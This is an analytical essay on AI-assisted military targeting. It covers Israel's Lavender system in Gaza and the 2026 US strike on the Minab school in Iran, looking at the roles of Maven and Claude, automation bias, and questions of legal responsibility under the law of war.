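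The Jewish Chronicle argues that armed forces estimate civilian deaths to prevent them. It cites Sarit Zehavi, a reserve officer who helped develop the IDF's method, who says that an estimate can lead commanders to change the weapon, warn residents or cancel the strike. This is a fair defence of making estimates, and B.'s difficulty when the limit was five shows that estimates can restrain an army if the limit is low enough. But setting one number in advance for strikes on all junior members skips the judgement that proportionality requires, so the IDF's denial that it assessed strikes by category matters.

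Pressure for more targets made both problems worse. Ynetnews, summarising The Guardian's report, quotes an intelligence officer who said superiors were "always pressuring us". A source for +972's first report said his unit felt judged by how many targets it produced. When the number of attacks fell, another officer added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative. Such pressure increases classification errors if officers respond by lowering the threshold, and it leaves them less time to notice the errors.

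### What the software changed

The heaviest bombing began before the army reportedly adopted Lavender's results wholesale. By the IDF's count, it struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 540 a day. Half were what it calls power targets, such as high-rise blocks and public buildings. Over the first 35 days it struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war, it struck between 100 and 125 a day.

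The clearest change is that the army did not run out of targets. Intelligence sources told +972 that in 2014 and 2021 the air force, making 100 to 200 strikes a day, had exhausted the targets of military value within weeks. Software that links tens of thousands of people to their homes gives the army far more targets. A policy of killing every junior member at home would have been very difficult to carry out without such software, because confirming that one person was a member and finding out when he was at home used to take long, complex work.

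Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, regards the campaign as genocide and argues that Israel could not have carried it out on this scale without AI. He cites a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes and Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets," and demanded that it bring down buildings.

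That anecdote can also support the opposite conclusion. A government that did not care about targets might have bombed just as heavily without the software, by choosing more high-rises or whole neighbourhoods. Ben Daniel's point about legal approval is stronger. The law of war assesses attacks one at a time, and software can supply a name and a file for each of thousands of strikes. Each strike may then look defensible to the officer who approves it, even though nobody has to justify the strikes as a whole.

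### Dignity and the score

According to the dignity argument, no one should be deliberately killed unless a human being has weighed a reason for killing that particular person. Lavender scored men by how closely their contacts, phone use and movements resembled those of known militants, and in Ben Daniel's words, the people of Gaza became "scores on a list". An officer who orders a man's death because of his score has not considered him as an individual.

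War has always involved killing people as members of a group. A soldier may shoot an enemy in uniform without knowing anything else about him, and the IDF applies a similar rule to members of armed groups. But a person in uniform knows that he is wearing it and can surrender, whereas a man in Gaza cannot see the score the software gives him, find out that a second-hand phone has raised it, or show that it is wrong.

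How far the objection applies to Lavender depends on how analysts vetted the people it marked, which is disputed. If they investigated each person independently, as the IDF maintains, a high score was only a reason to look at him, much like an informant's tip. If a high score was enough to make someone a target, the objection is serious even for people whom Lavender identified correctly. It does less to explain what was wrong with the deaths of their relatives, because Lavender did not select them. Officers counted the wives and children in those houses and compared the number with a limit, which armed forces can do without AI.

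### Distance and responsibility

Another argument is that software weakens people's sense of responsibility, because they see a list on a screen and share the decision with a machine. Some of the testimony is consistent with this. B. said of Lavender that "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The officer who added 1,200 people to the tracking system said that the decision seemed serious only in retrospect.

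But distance from the victims cannot be the whole explanation, because some officers heard them. In their essay, Abraham and Szor describe one who knew of hundreds of cases in which a family was going about its normal life. He heard a television programme, a prayer, a baby crying and men talking to their wives, and still gave the order to bomb. He said the aim was to destroy. Surveillance had brought him closer to these families than most bomber crews come to the people they bomb.

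The division of the work may matter more than physical distance. One person sets the threshold, another confirms that the voice is male, another estimates the civilian deaths and another authorises the strike. The Jewish Chronicle's defence that intelligence officers do not take the final decision shows how each person involved can regard the killing as someone else's choice. The witnesses are a weak basis for general claims because they agreed to talk to a critical journalist. Whether they feel guilty or indifferent does not settle who is criminally responsible.

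### Would a machine be more humane?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that autonomous machines might one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A machine feels no fear, so it can hold its fire until a target is clearly identified, even if it risks being destroyed. It also has no desire for revenge. Arkin compares such machines with real soldiers, some of whom commit war crimes. He would build limits into the machines to prevent unlawful attacks.

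B. made nearly the same case for Lavender. He said he trusted statistics far more than a soldier whose friend had died two days earlier, and that everyone in his unit, including him, had lost people on 7 October. He has a point, since an angry analyst working alone might see a militant in every young man. Lavender would at least give the same score to two people whose data were identical.

However, the people who decided how to use the scores did feel anger. B. described the early atmosphere as vindictive, and D., another officer, thought the policy on civilian deaths contained an element of revenge. The software made it possible to apply a policy shaped by anger to tens of thousands of people.

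This does not refute Arkin, whose proposal depends on machines that can refrain from attacking. Lavender had no such function; it produced names, and produced more when officers lowered the threshold. A fair test of his claim would compare civilian deaths in similar strikes, under the same rules, with and without the software. Neither the IDF nor its critics have published such a comparison.

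## How an error put the Minab school on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US military records still listed the building as part of a naval base years after it had become a school.

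The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found that the strike was American, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026). The fullest account of the later findings is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's full inquiry. These officials spoke anonymously about an unpublished report, so much of what is known about the errors depends on their word.

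### The death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. Teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children early. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes a father who fetched his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven. They told him that their own father was on the way, and ten minutes later the boy's father heard the explosions.

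Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, later identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The Associated Press reports that Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168.

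Other Iranian figures are higher. In March, Iranian officials spoke of at least 175 dead. State media use the figure 168, which the Associated Press gives as the total. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, instead gives it as the number of children, with another 14 adults killed. Airwars' count is the best evidence because it is based on individual identities. The prosecutor's total is almost the same, and he had no obvious reason to understate the deaths. The figure of 168 children is therefore probably a misreading of the total.

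### What Maven and Claude do

The Maven Smart System combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications, into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems. According to his description, as summarised in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), an officer selects a target on the screen, and Maven proposes which unit should strike it, from which direction and with which weapon. The officer can then order the attack in the same program.

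Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did within Maven. Klare writes that Claude was added to Maven in late 2024, and that commanders can use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. After a strike, he says, the system can use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, in which language models scan and summarise relevant documents. According to The New York Times, Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

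Some of the disagreement may arise because reporters describe the same task differently. If an officer asks for naval sites near the Strait of Hormuz and the model returns a ranked list from existing records, one reporter may call this summarising and another suggesting targets. None of these accounts establishes whether Claude did anything with the record for the Minab school. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from supplying the armed forces, in a dispute over limits on use.

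### A base that became a school

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that the Iranians fenced the building off from the base between 2013 and 2016. They also removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. The school mainly served families with ties to the Guard or the state, but other local children also attended. Albergotti notes that anyone could have found the school online, since Reuters came across it in Iranian business listings.

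At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the main database that the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder identifies that database as MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

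The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees both databases, had focused less on Iran's navy than on Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. Skilled staff were also scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, calls targeting a dying career field after two decades of counterterrorism. He says that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

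The DIA sent data on the building to US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the war, with a code that marked it as a military target. Centcom officers used this outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images.

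NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times finding that the targeting officials' images were seven years old and did not show the school. But a commercial image from 2018 already showed a football pitch and play markings. The military's images may have been older or less clear than the report implies. It is also possible that the signs of a school were visible and nobody recognised them, in which case a newer image might not have helped unless somebody compared it with an older one and asked what the building was for.

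### Warnings and missing reviewers

In July, sources told CNN that the platform used to develop targets had repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed the prompts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Centcom did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. If the sources are right, the age of the database entry was known before the attack, even if nobody at headquarters knew that the building was a school.

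Another safeguard is target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it before the first strikes of a new campaign. The Decoder reports that Centcom reviewed its targets beforehand but that it is unclear whether anyone began the vetting.

Staff who specialise in reducing civilian harm might also have questioned the target. The Pentagon had expanded these teams after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The Los Angeles Times reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them, cutting several teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in total. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because leaders had decided not to involve the team in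 planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and officials do not know whether one would have raised doubts about the building.

The cuts also stopped work on the no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that colleagues already knew the list was out of date. *Amid Mounting War Casualties, Pete Hegseth “Defunded and Impeded” Efforts to Protect* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general has since described the department's civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive".

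People still reviewed the target. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally help approve targets, and The New Indian Express reports that officials found confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Suppose five reviewers each miss one error in five. If they check independently, all five miss the same error only about once in 3,000 cases. But if they all rely on the same database entry, their five reviews are little better than one. A lawyer who is told that a building is a naval headquarters can assess whether attacking it would be lawful, but has no reason to suspect that it is a school.

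### One target every 86 seconds

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, they struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes.

These figures measure the pace of attack, but they don't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people worked in parallel and had begun before the war. But Bloomberg's sources said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets. The New Indian Express reported that the collapse of negotiations with Iran left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. Staff used to take hours to compile a list of proposed targets and match it to the aims of an operation, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes.

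Analysts could have used the time Maven saved to check the targets. Fifty analysts working eight hours a day could have spent an extra hour on each of 1,000 targets in two and a half days. According to The New York Times, the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's combatant commands. Commanders could also have postponed strikes on the targets with the oldest records. The naval compound was a fixed site, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it had to be hit on the first morning.

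Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, says in the NDTV article that forces under attack may have no time to plan, but that haste is harder to excuse when a government chooses when to start a war and has selected the targets beforehand. The usual defence of such haste is that a massive first strike protects one's own troops by disabling the enemy before it can respond. That could justify hitting missile launchers within minutes, but it is a weaker reason for including a building whose file was years out of date.

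Even a small error rate matters at high volume, as it did with Patriot in 2003. If one record in 1,000 wrongly described a civilian building as military, a campaign against 13,000 targets would include 13 such buildings, though nobody has published the real rate.

### Human error or too much trust in software

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error. Albergotti reached the same conclusion a week later after speaking to former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said that Centcom had probably taken the compound from a list compiled over decades, and that AI was mostly used to find unknown or moving targets. A similar error long before Maven existed gives this view some support. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed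 three people because the CIA had used outdated maps.

Six months later, Bloomberg's sources focused instead on how staff had used Maven. They said some Centcom personnel had relied too much on its AI and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is not clear why they expected this. The sources also said that staff had fed the school site into Maven with its old label, and that it had become one of the recommended targets for the first day.

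Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government was primarily responsible for the data's quality, but that users of such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contract.

The September sources were closer to the completed inquiry than those who spoke in March, when it had barely begun. Those September sources may still have reason to share the blame with a contractor, and Palantir has a commercial reason to reject it. A former CIA director, quoted in NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026), said in November that he believed a human had made the decision, with help from AI in targeting. His remark fits either account, because nobody with knowledge of the inquiry has claimed that software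 ordered the strike.

The March and September explanations also overlap. People are at fault if they expect a program to perform a check that nobody assigned to it, but they can make that mistake only if they have such a program. It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The wrong label existed before anyone entered it into the system, and the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list in any case. But a slower process would probably have produced fewer targets for the first day and left more time to question each one. Evidence of how Maven ranked the site and what its users saw on screen would help to settle this, but it has not become public.

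The CNN report complicates the charge of overreliance. If a targeting platform did show users warnings that the data were old, the main failure was the decision to ignore them. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a program other than Maven, or if the people who dismissed them passed the target on without mentioning them. An officer who handled the target later might then have seen no warning and assumed the data were sound.

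### Could better software have caught the change?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. A program can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and search far more public information than a team of analysts can. According to his sources, reviewers who noticed an anomaly in the last day or two before a strike would normally have asked for such a comparison, but nobody has established whether anyone asked for one in this case. Targeting experts have also proposed automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with people investigating any mismatch.

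This is a good use for AI, because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but harms no civilians. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sites on a list have changed from military to civilian use. A program that detects 90 per cent of these changes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other sites would produce about 59 alerts, nine of which would be correct. At half an hour per alert, ten analysts could investigate them all in about three hours. The program would miss one changed site, so the lack of an alert would not prove that a site was still in military use.

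Palantir reportedly added a similar check after the strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and has already found some anomalies. This suggests that the check was technically feasible, though it does not show that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier. The source gave no figures for the errors the new function has found or missed. The function could also worsen overreliance, since staff who wrongly expected Maven to find stale data before would now have some reason to expect it.

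Better detection also cannot help if commanders dismiss the results. They reportedly bypassed simple prompts about old data because they were in a hurry, and they might have done the same with 59 more alerts on the eve of a war. A rule that blocks a strike until someone resolves the alert would be a stronger safeguard, but it would also slow the campaign, which commanders were apparently unwilling to accept.

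Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says get more blame for each accident than human drivers despite having far fewer fatal ones. Regulators can divide car crashes by miles driven, but the Pentagon has published no comparable count of wrongly chosen targets with and without Maven. AI could plausibly prevent civilian deaths through particular checks, such as detecting a new playground, but this benefit remains unproven for the campaign as a whole. Albergotti also warns that automation could produce deadly errors on a large scale, because it increases the number of strikes.

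### Experiments on automation bias

In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experiments suggest two reasons. People sometimes follow wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, and sometimes overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, which they call an error of omission. Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data, which fits the description of an error of omission.

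Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, although their gauges showed them. Students without the aid missed about 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

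For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds in a headquarters, a short introduction to a new system could leave officers more trusting of it than no training would. The answers also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

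In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot gave them random advice. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

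The participants in these studies were students, online volunteers and members of the public, so the percentages do not apply directly to Centcom. Targeting officers have more training and know that the deaths will be real, but they work under orders and deadlines, and may have to justify a delay to a superior. The experiments also gave people evidence they could use to correct the machine, such as a gauge or their own memory of an image. The reviewers of the Minab target may have had only the old label and old images, in which case even a sceptical officer would have had to look for further evidence.

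### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened its full inquiry in March under a general from outside Centcom, and Centcom received the findings in April. As of early July it had not ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen quotes a source as saying that Centcom had "locked down" the investigation, including interviews that could have helped commanders avoid mistakes in later strikes. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that last stage, and that the delay was due to failures that went back years and involved many layers. After the Kabul strike in 2021, by comparison, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

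In September, UN investigators said they had reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike was a war crime. The next month, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the Pentagon's findings on the strike until after the 3 November midterms at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). The Pentagon said only that its investigation was continuing.

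Congress has tried to force the Pentagon to share the report. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give it to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but this deadline has little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the work is unfinished. *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Senate version would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the department releases information on the strike. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that negotiators were still working on the bill in early December. There was no sign by then that the Pentagon had published the report.

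## Who can be held responsible for the Minab strike

The Pentagon's inquiry is secret, so the most detailed public judgement on responsibility for the Minab strike comes from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran. The UN Human Rights Council set up this panel of three experts in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. On 17 September 2026 the mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at the school. In the same report it accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity, which makes its findings hard to dismiss as biased towards Iran.

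### How the UN mission reached its finding

*UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), published by the activist news site YAC News, reports that the investigators interviewed 73 people for their whole report and studied satellite images, videos and analyses of the munitions. They counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved.

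The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. Europa Press' *EEUU afea "disparates sin sentido" de la ONU* reports that the naval compound was about 70 metres away and that the mission had no information that anyone was using the school for military purposes. If the mission is right, the United States cannot argue that a missile went astray or that the deaths were a side effect of hitting the base.

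The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* reports that the U.N. mission found the United States had failed "to do everything feasible to verify" that the building was a military target. According to the mission, the United States neither updated its databases nor consulted public information that would have revealed a school. The mission considered this reckless, not merely negligent, because in its view the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object."

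The claim about awareness is the hardest to support, because the mission had no access to the people who planned the strike. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The mission acknowledges in its report that it lacks American answers and the full results of the Pentagon's inquiry. According to The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran*, the report also criticises a "deprioritisation" of civilian protection in public statements by the president and the defence secretary. These statements are evidence of the climate in which officers worked, but they only weakly indicate what any officer knew about a particular building.

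"Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes. It can only make recommendations, which include full compensation for victims and independent investigations, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

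Reuters at first mistakenly reported that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. The corrected version, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026), refers instead to the school's closeness to the naval complex. This correction changes the main legal question from whether killing a commander could justify the expected deaths of the children to whether anyone checked what the building was.

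### The American reply and two doubts about the reasoning

White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly accused the Human Rights Council of decades of "unserious nonsense" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department told Voice of America's Ukrainian service that it gave the findings no credibility, and noted that the United States had left the council in February 2025. Neither reply disputed any specific fact about the strike. In June, Donald Trump had said that "nobody" purposefully attacked the school, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission did not claim otherwise, because recklessness does not require an intent to kill children. The closest thing to an official admission came on 19 May, when Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated"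 the strike with an American missile.

Some lawyers who are highly critical of the war also have doubts about the report. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the report's war-crime reasoning, although the writer has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in Iran. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

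The word "indiscriminate" is one difficulty, because it usually describes attacks that nobody aims or can aim, such as unguided rockets fired at a city. The missiles at Minab hit their intended building. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) offers the mission a more helpful definition, under which an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a known military objective. A building that nobody has properly checked is arguably not a known military objective. A stricter reader would call the strike a mistaken attack on a civilian object, which is a war crime only if the attacker had a guilty state of mind.

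The other difficulty is deciding whose state of mind counts, because only individuals can go to prison. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed, and senior commanders reportedly knew in 2026 that some of their records were old, but nobody has shown that any one person knew both things. The mission instead attributes the awareness to the United States as a whole.

### The rules that bind the United States

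The United States has ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States and Iran both signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so it did not apply as a treaty in this war. Most of its important rules apply anyway as custom, meaning that states follow them because they believe the law requires it. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as custom, though not every phrase the protocol uses to define them. Since a 2023 revision, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has instructed commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military target.

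Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. The court could take the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred it, and the United States can veto a referral. Any trial of an American would therefore most likely take place in an American court or court martial. Iran and some other countries could bring charges but would struggle to arrest anyone.

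### What Article 57 requires when software proposes a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) describes the missiles striking in rapid succession, so this last duty could hardly have saved the pupils at Minab.

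Several states have said that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The law therefore requires more of planners who choose when a war starts than of a crew under fire.

The article does not mention software, but its wording places the duty to verify targets on people, and they cannot pass that duty to a system like Maven by accepting its list of targets. The system's recommendation also does not help verify a target if the target's label came from the database that the planners are supposed to check, as it reportedly did at Minab.

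How much checking is enough depends on what the planners know about the system. If trials have shown that it mislabels one case in 10,000, a brief look at a recent image may be reasonable. If nobody has measured the error rate, or the records are years old, reasonable planners would want a new image and a search of public sources before firing. Checking a building this way might take an analyst an hour.

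Software can also raise the standard, because it makes more checks feasible. Now that Maven can reportedly re-examine the intelligence behind a target, an officer will find it harder to justify skipping that check. An army that uses software to find 1,000 targets in a day would find it difficult to argue that it could not also use software to look for schools among them, although the law does not automatically require an army to buy every new tool.

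### The officer who approved the strike

Whether the officer who approved the strike committed a crime depends mainly on what that officer knew. Opinio Juris notes that war crimes are only a subset of breaches of the law of war. The table shows how the legal result of an attack on a school changes with the state of mind of the person responsible.

| What the person knew | Crime under the International Criminal Court's statute | War crime on the mission's reading | Breach of the duty to verify |
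|---|---|---|---|
| That it was a school | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That there was a substantial risk it was civilian | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing, but a careful officer would have found out | No | No | Yes |
| Nothing, after reasonable checks | No | No | No |

Lawyers disagree about the second row. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of unlawful attacks on civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have read this as excluding recklessness. An American military commander said in 2016 that the term "war crime" is usually reserved for intentional acts.

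In March a group of legal experts wrote in a public letter that the strike probably violated the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless. Just Security, a law website, published a response arguing that mistakes happen in war and that their legality depends on whether they were reasonable in the circumstances. The response said that judging this strike required more investigation, and did not claim that it was reasonable. Both sides would want to know what the officers saw, so they disagree less than it may seem.

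A war crimes conviction looks unlikely on the published facts. Officials say that confidence in the military label stayed high, and courts judge an officer on the information available at the time. An officer who received the file with a firm label and no warning made an honest mistake. The case would change if the officer had seen a prompt to re-verify the record and dismissed it. American military law can also punish negligence, through charges such as dereliction of duty or negligent homicide, so an officer who committed no war crime could still face a court martial.

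### Commanders

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if subordinates commit crimes and the commander knew or had reason to know but failed to prevent or punish them. It applies, for example, to generals who ignore their troops' murder of prisoners. It is of little use in the Minab case because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and none did if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake.

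Commanders can still be guilty of their own reckless decisions. The evidence against them is stronger than the evidence against the approving officer, because CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed the prompts about old intelligence to save time. An article on the law website Lawfare urges investigators to also examine whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to civilian-protection staff helped to enable the attack. However, those cuts were a policy decision, and a prosecutor would have to show that Hegseth foresaw a substantial risk of this kind of strike and that the missing staff would probably have prevented it. Officials do not know whether the staff would have done so.

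The size of the campaign makes recklessness harder to apply. If 1 per cent of the records behind 1,000 targets are wrong, the risk that any one target is civilian is 1 per cent, which a court might not call substantial. But the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A commander who knows these figures can be practically certain that at least one strike will hit a civilian building, without knowing which one. Even at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one such strike is 63 per cent. The law of war judges each attack separately, so it has no settled way to treat a commander who accepts a small risk in each of 1,000 attacks in one morning.

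The closest precedent is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A committee that reviewed NATO's air campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials at another agency had given them wrong information. Centcom's leaders could make much the same argument about the Defense Intelligence Agency. That argument is weaker if they really did disregard warnings that the agency's data were old.

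### The analysts who kept the database

The analysts who failed to correct the entry are even less likely to face prosecution. Many of them did not plan or decide on any attack, so Article 57 probably does not apply to them. They updated a record, or failed to, years before anyone used it to aim a missile. That may be negligent, but it is not a war crime unless they knew what would follow. The analyst who noticed and recorded the changes in 2019 seems to have done the job properly.

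Employers can punish such mistakes without a court. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Discipline like this can easily fall on the wrong person, because a targeting agency that leaves its databases unconnected will lose information however careful its analysts are. The officials who left MARS, the replacement database, years behind schedule had more power to prevent the Minab error than anyone who entered data.

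### The state

A state can be responsible for a breach of the law of war without any individual being found guilty. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has ratified, makes a warring state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. Victims do not have to identify the officer who made the mistake. The difference between what the analyst knew in 2019 and what the commanders knew in 2026 also matters less for state responsibility, because they all worked for the same government.

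The mission's case is therefore much stronger against the state than against any individual. The government could hardly argue that it had done everything feasible before a planned strike, given what its own records and commercial images showed. But it would not have breached this rule if its staff had made all reasonable checks and still been wrong.

Enforcement is the larger problem. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States has withdrawn from the treaty with Iran that once provided a basis for such cases. American law bars damages claims that arise from the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. The remaining option is negotiation. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued at the International Court, and in 1996 the United States, without admitting legal liability, agreed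 to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims.

### The software supplier

Families who sued Palantir in an American court would face two obstacles. The first is the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) after a Marine drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards. A contractor is not liable for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about.

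Under the last condition, Palantir's defence could be weaker if the company knew that Centcom staff were relying on Maven to flag stale data, the Pentagon did not know, and the company said nothing. There is no public evidence that this happened. It is also unclear how precisely the government specified the software, which Palantir updates constantly.

The second obstacle is the combat exception, which protects the government from lawsuits over combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), families of people killed on Flight 655 sued the government and the companies that built the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims, holding that the exception also protected the makers of weapons used in combat. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends to contractors, but a lawsuit over a system the military uses to choose missile targets would closely resemble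 *Koohi*.

Without such immunity, companies might refuse to supply the armed forces, or charge far more, because any battlefield mistake could lead to a lawsuit, and a trial could expose secret tactics. The immunity makes less sense when a supplier knows more than its customer about how the product fails, as is often the case with AI. The government can still use the contract to make a supplier pay for faults, but only the government can bring such a claim, and it has little reason to publicise its own mistakes.

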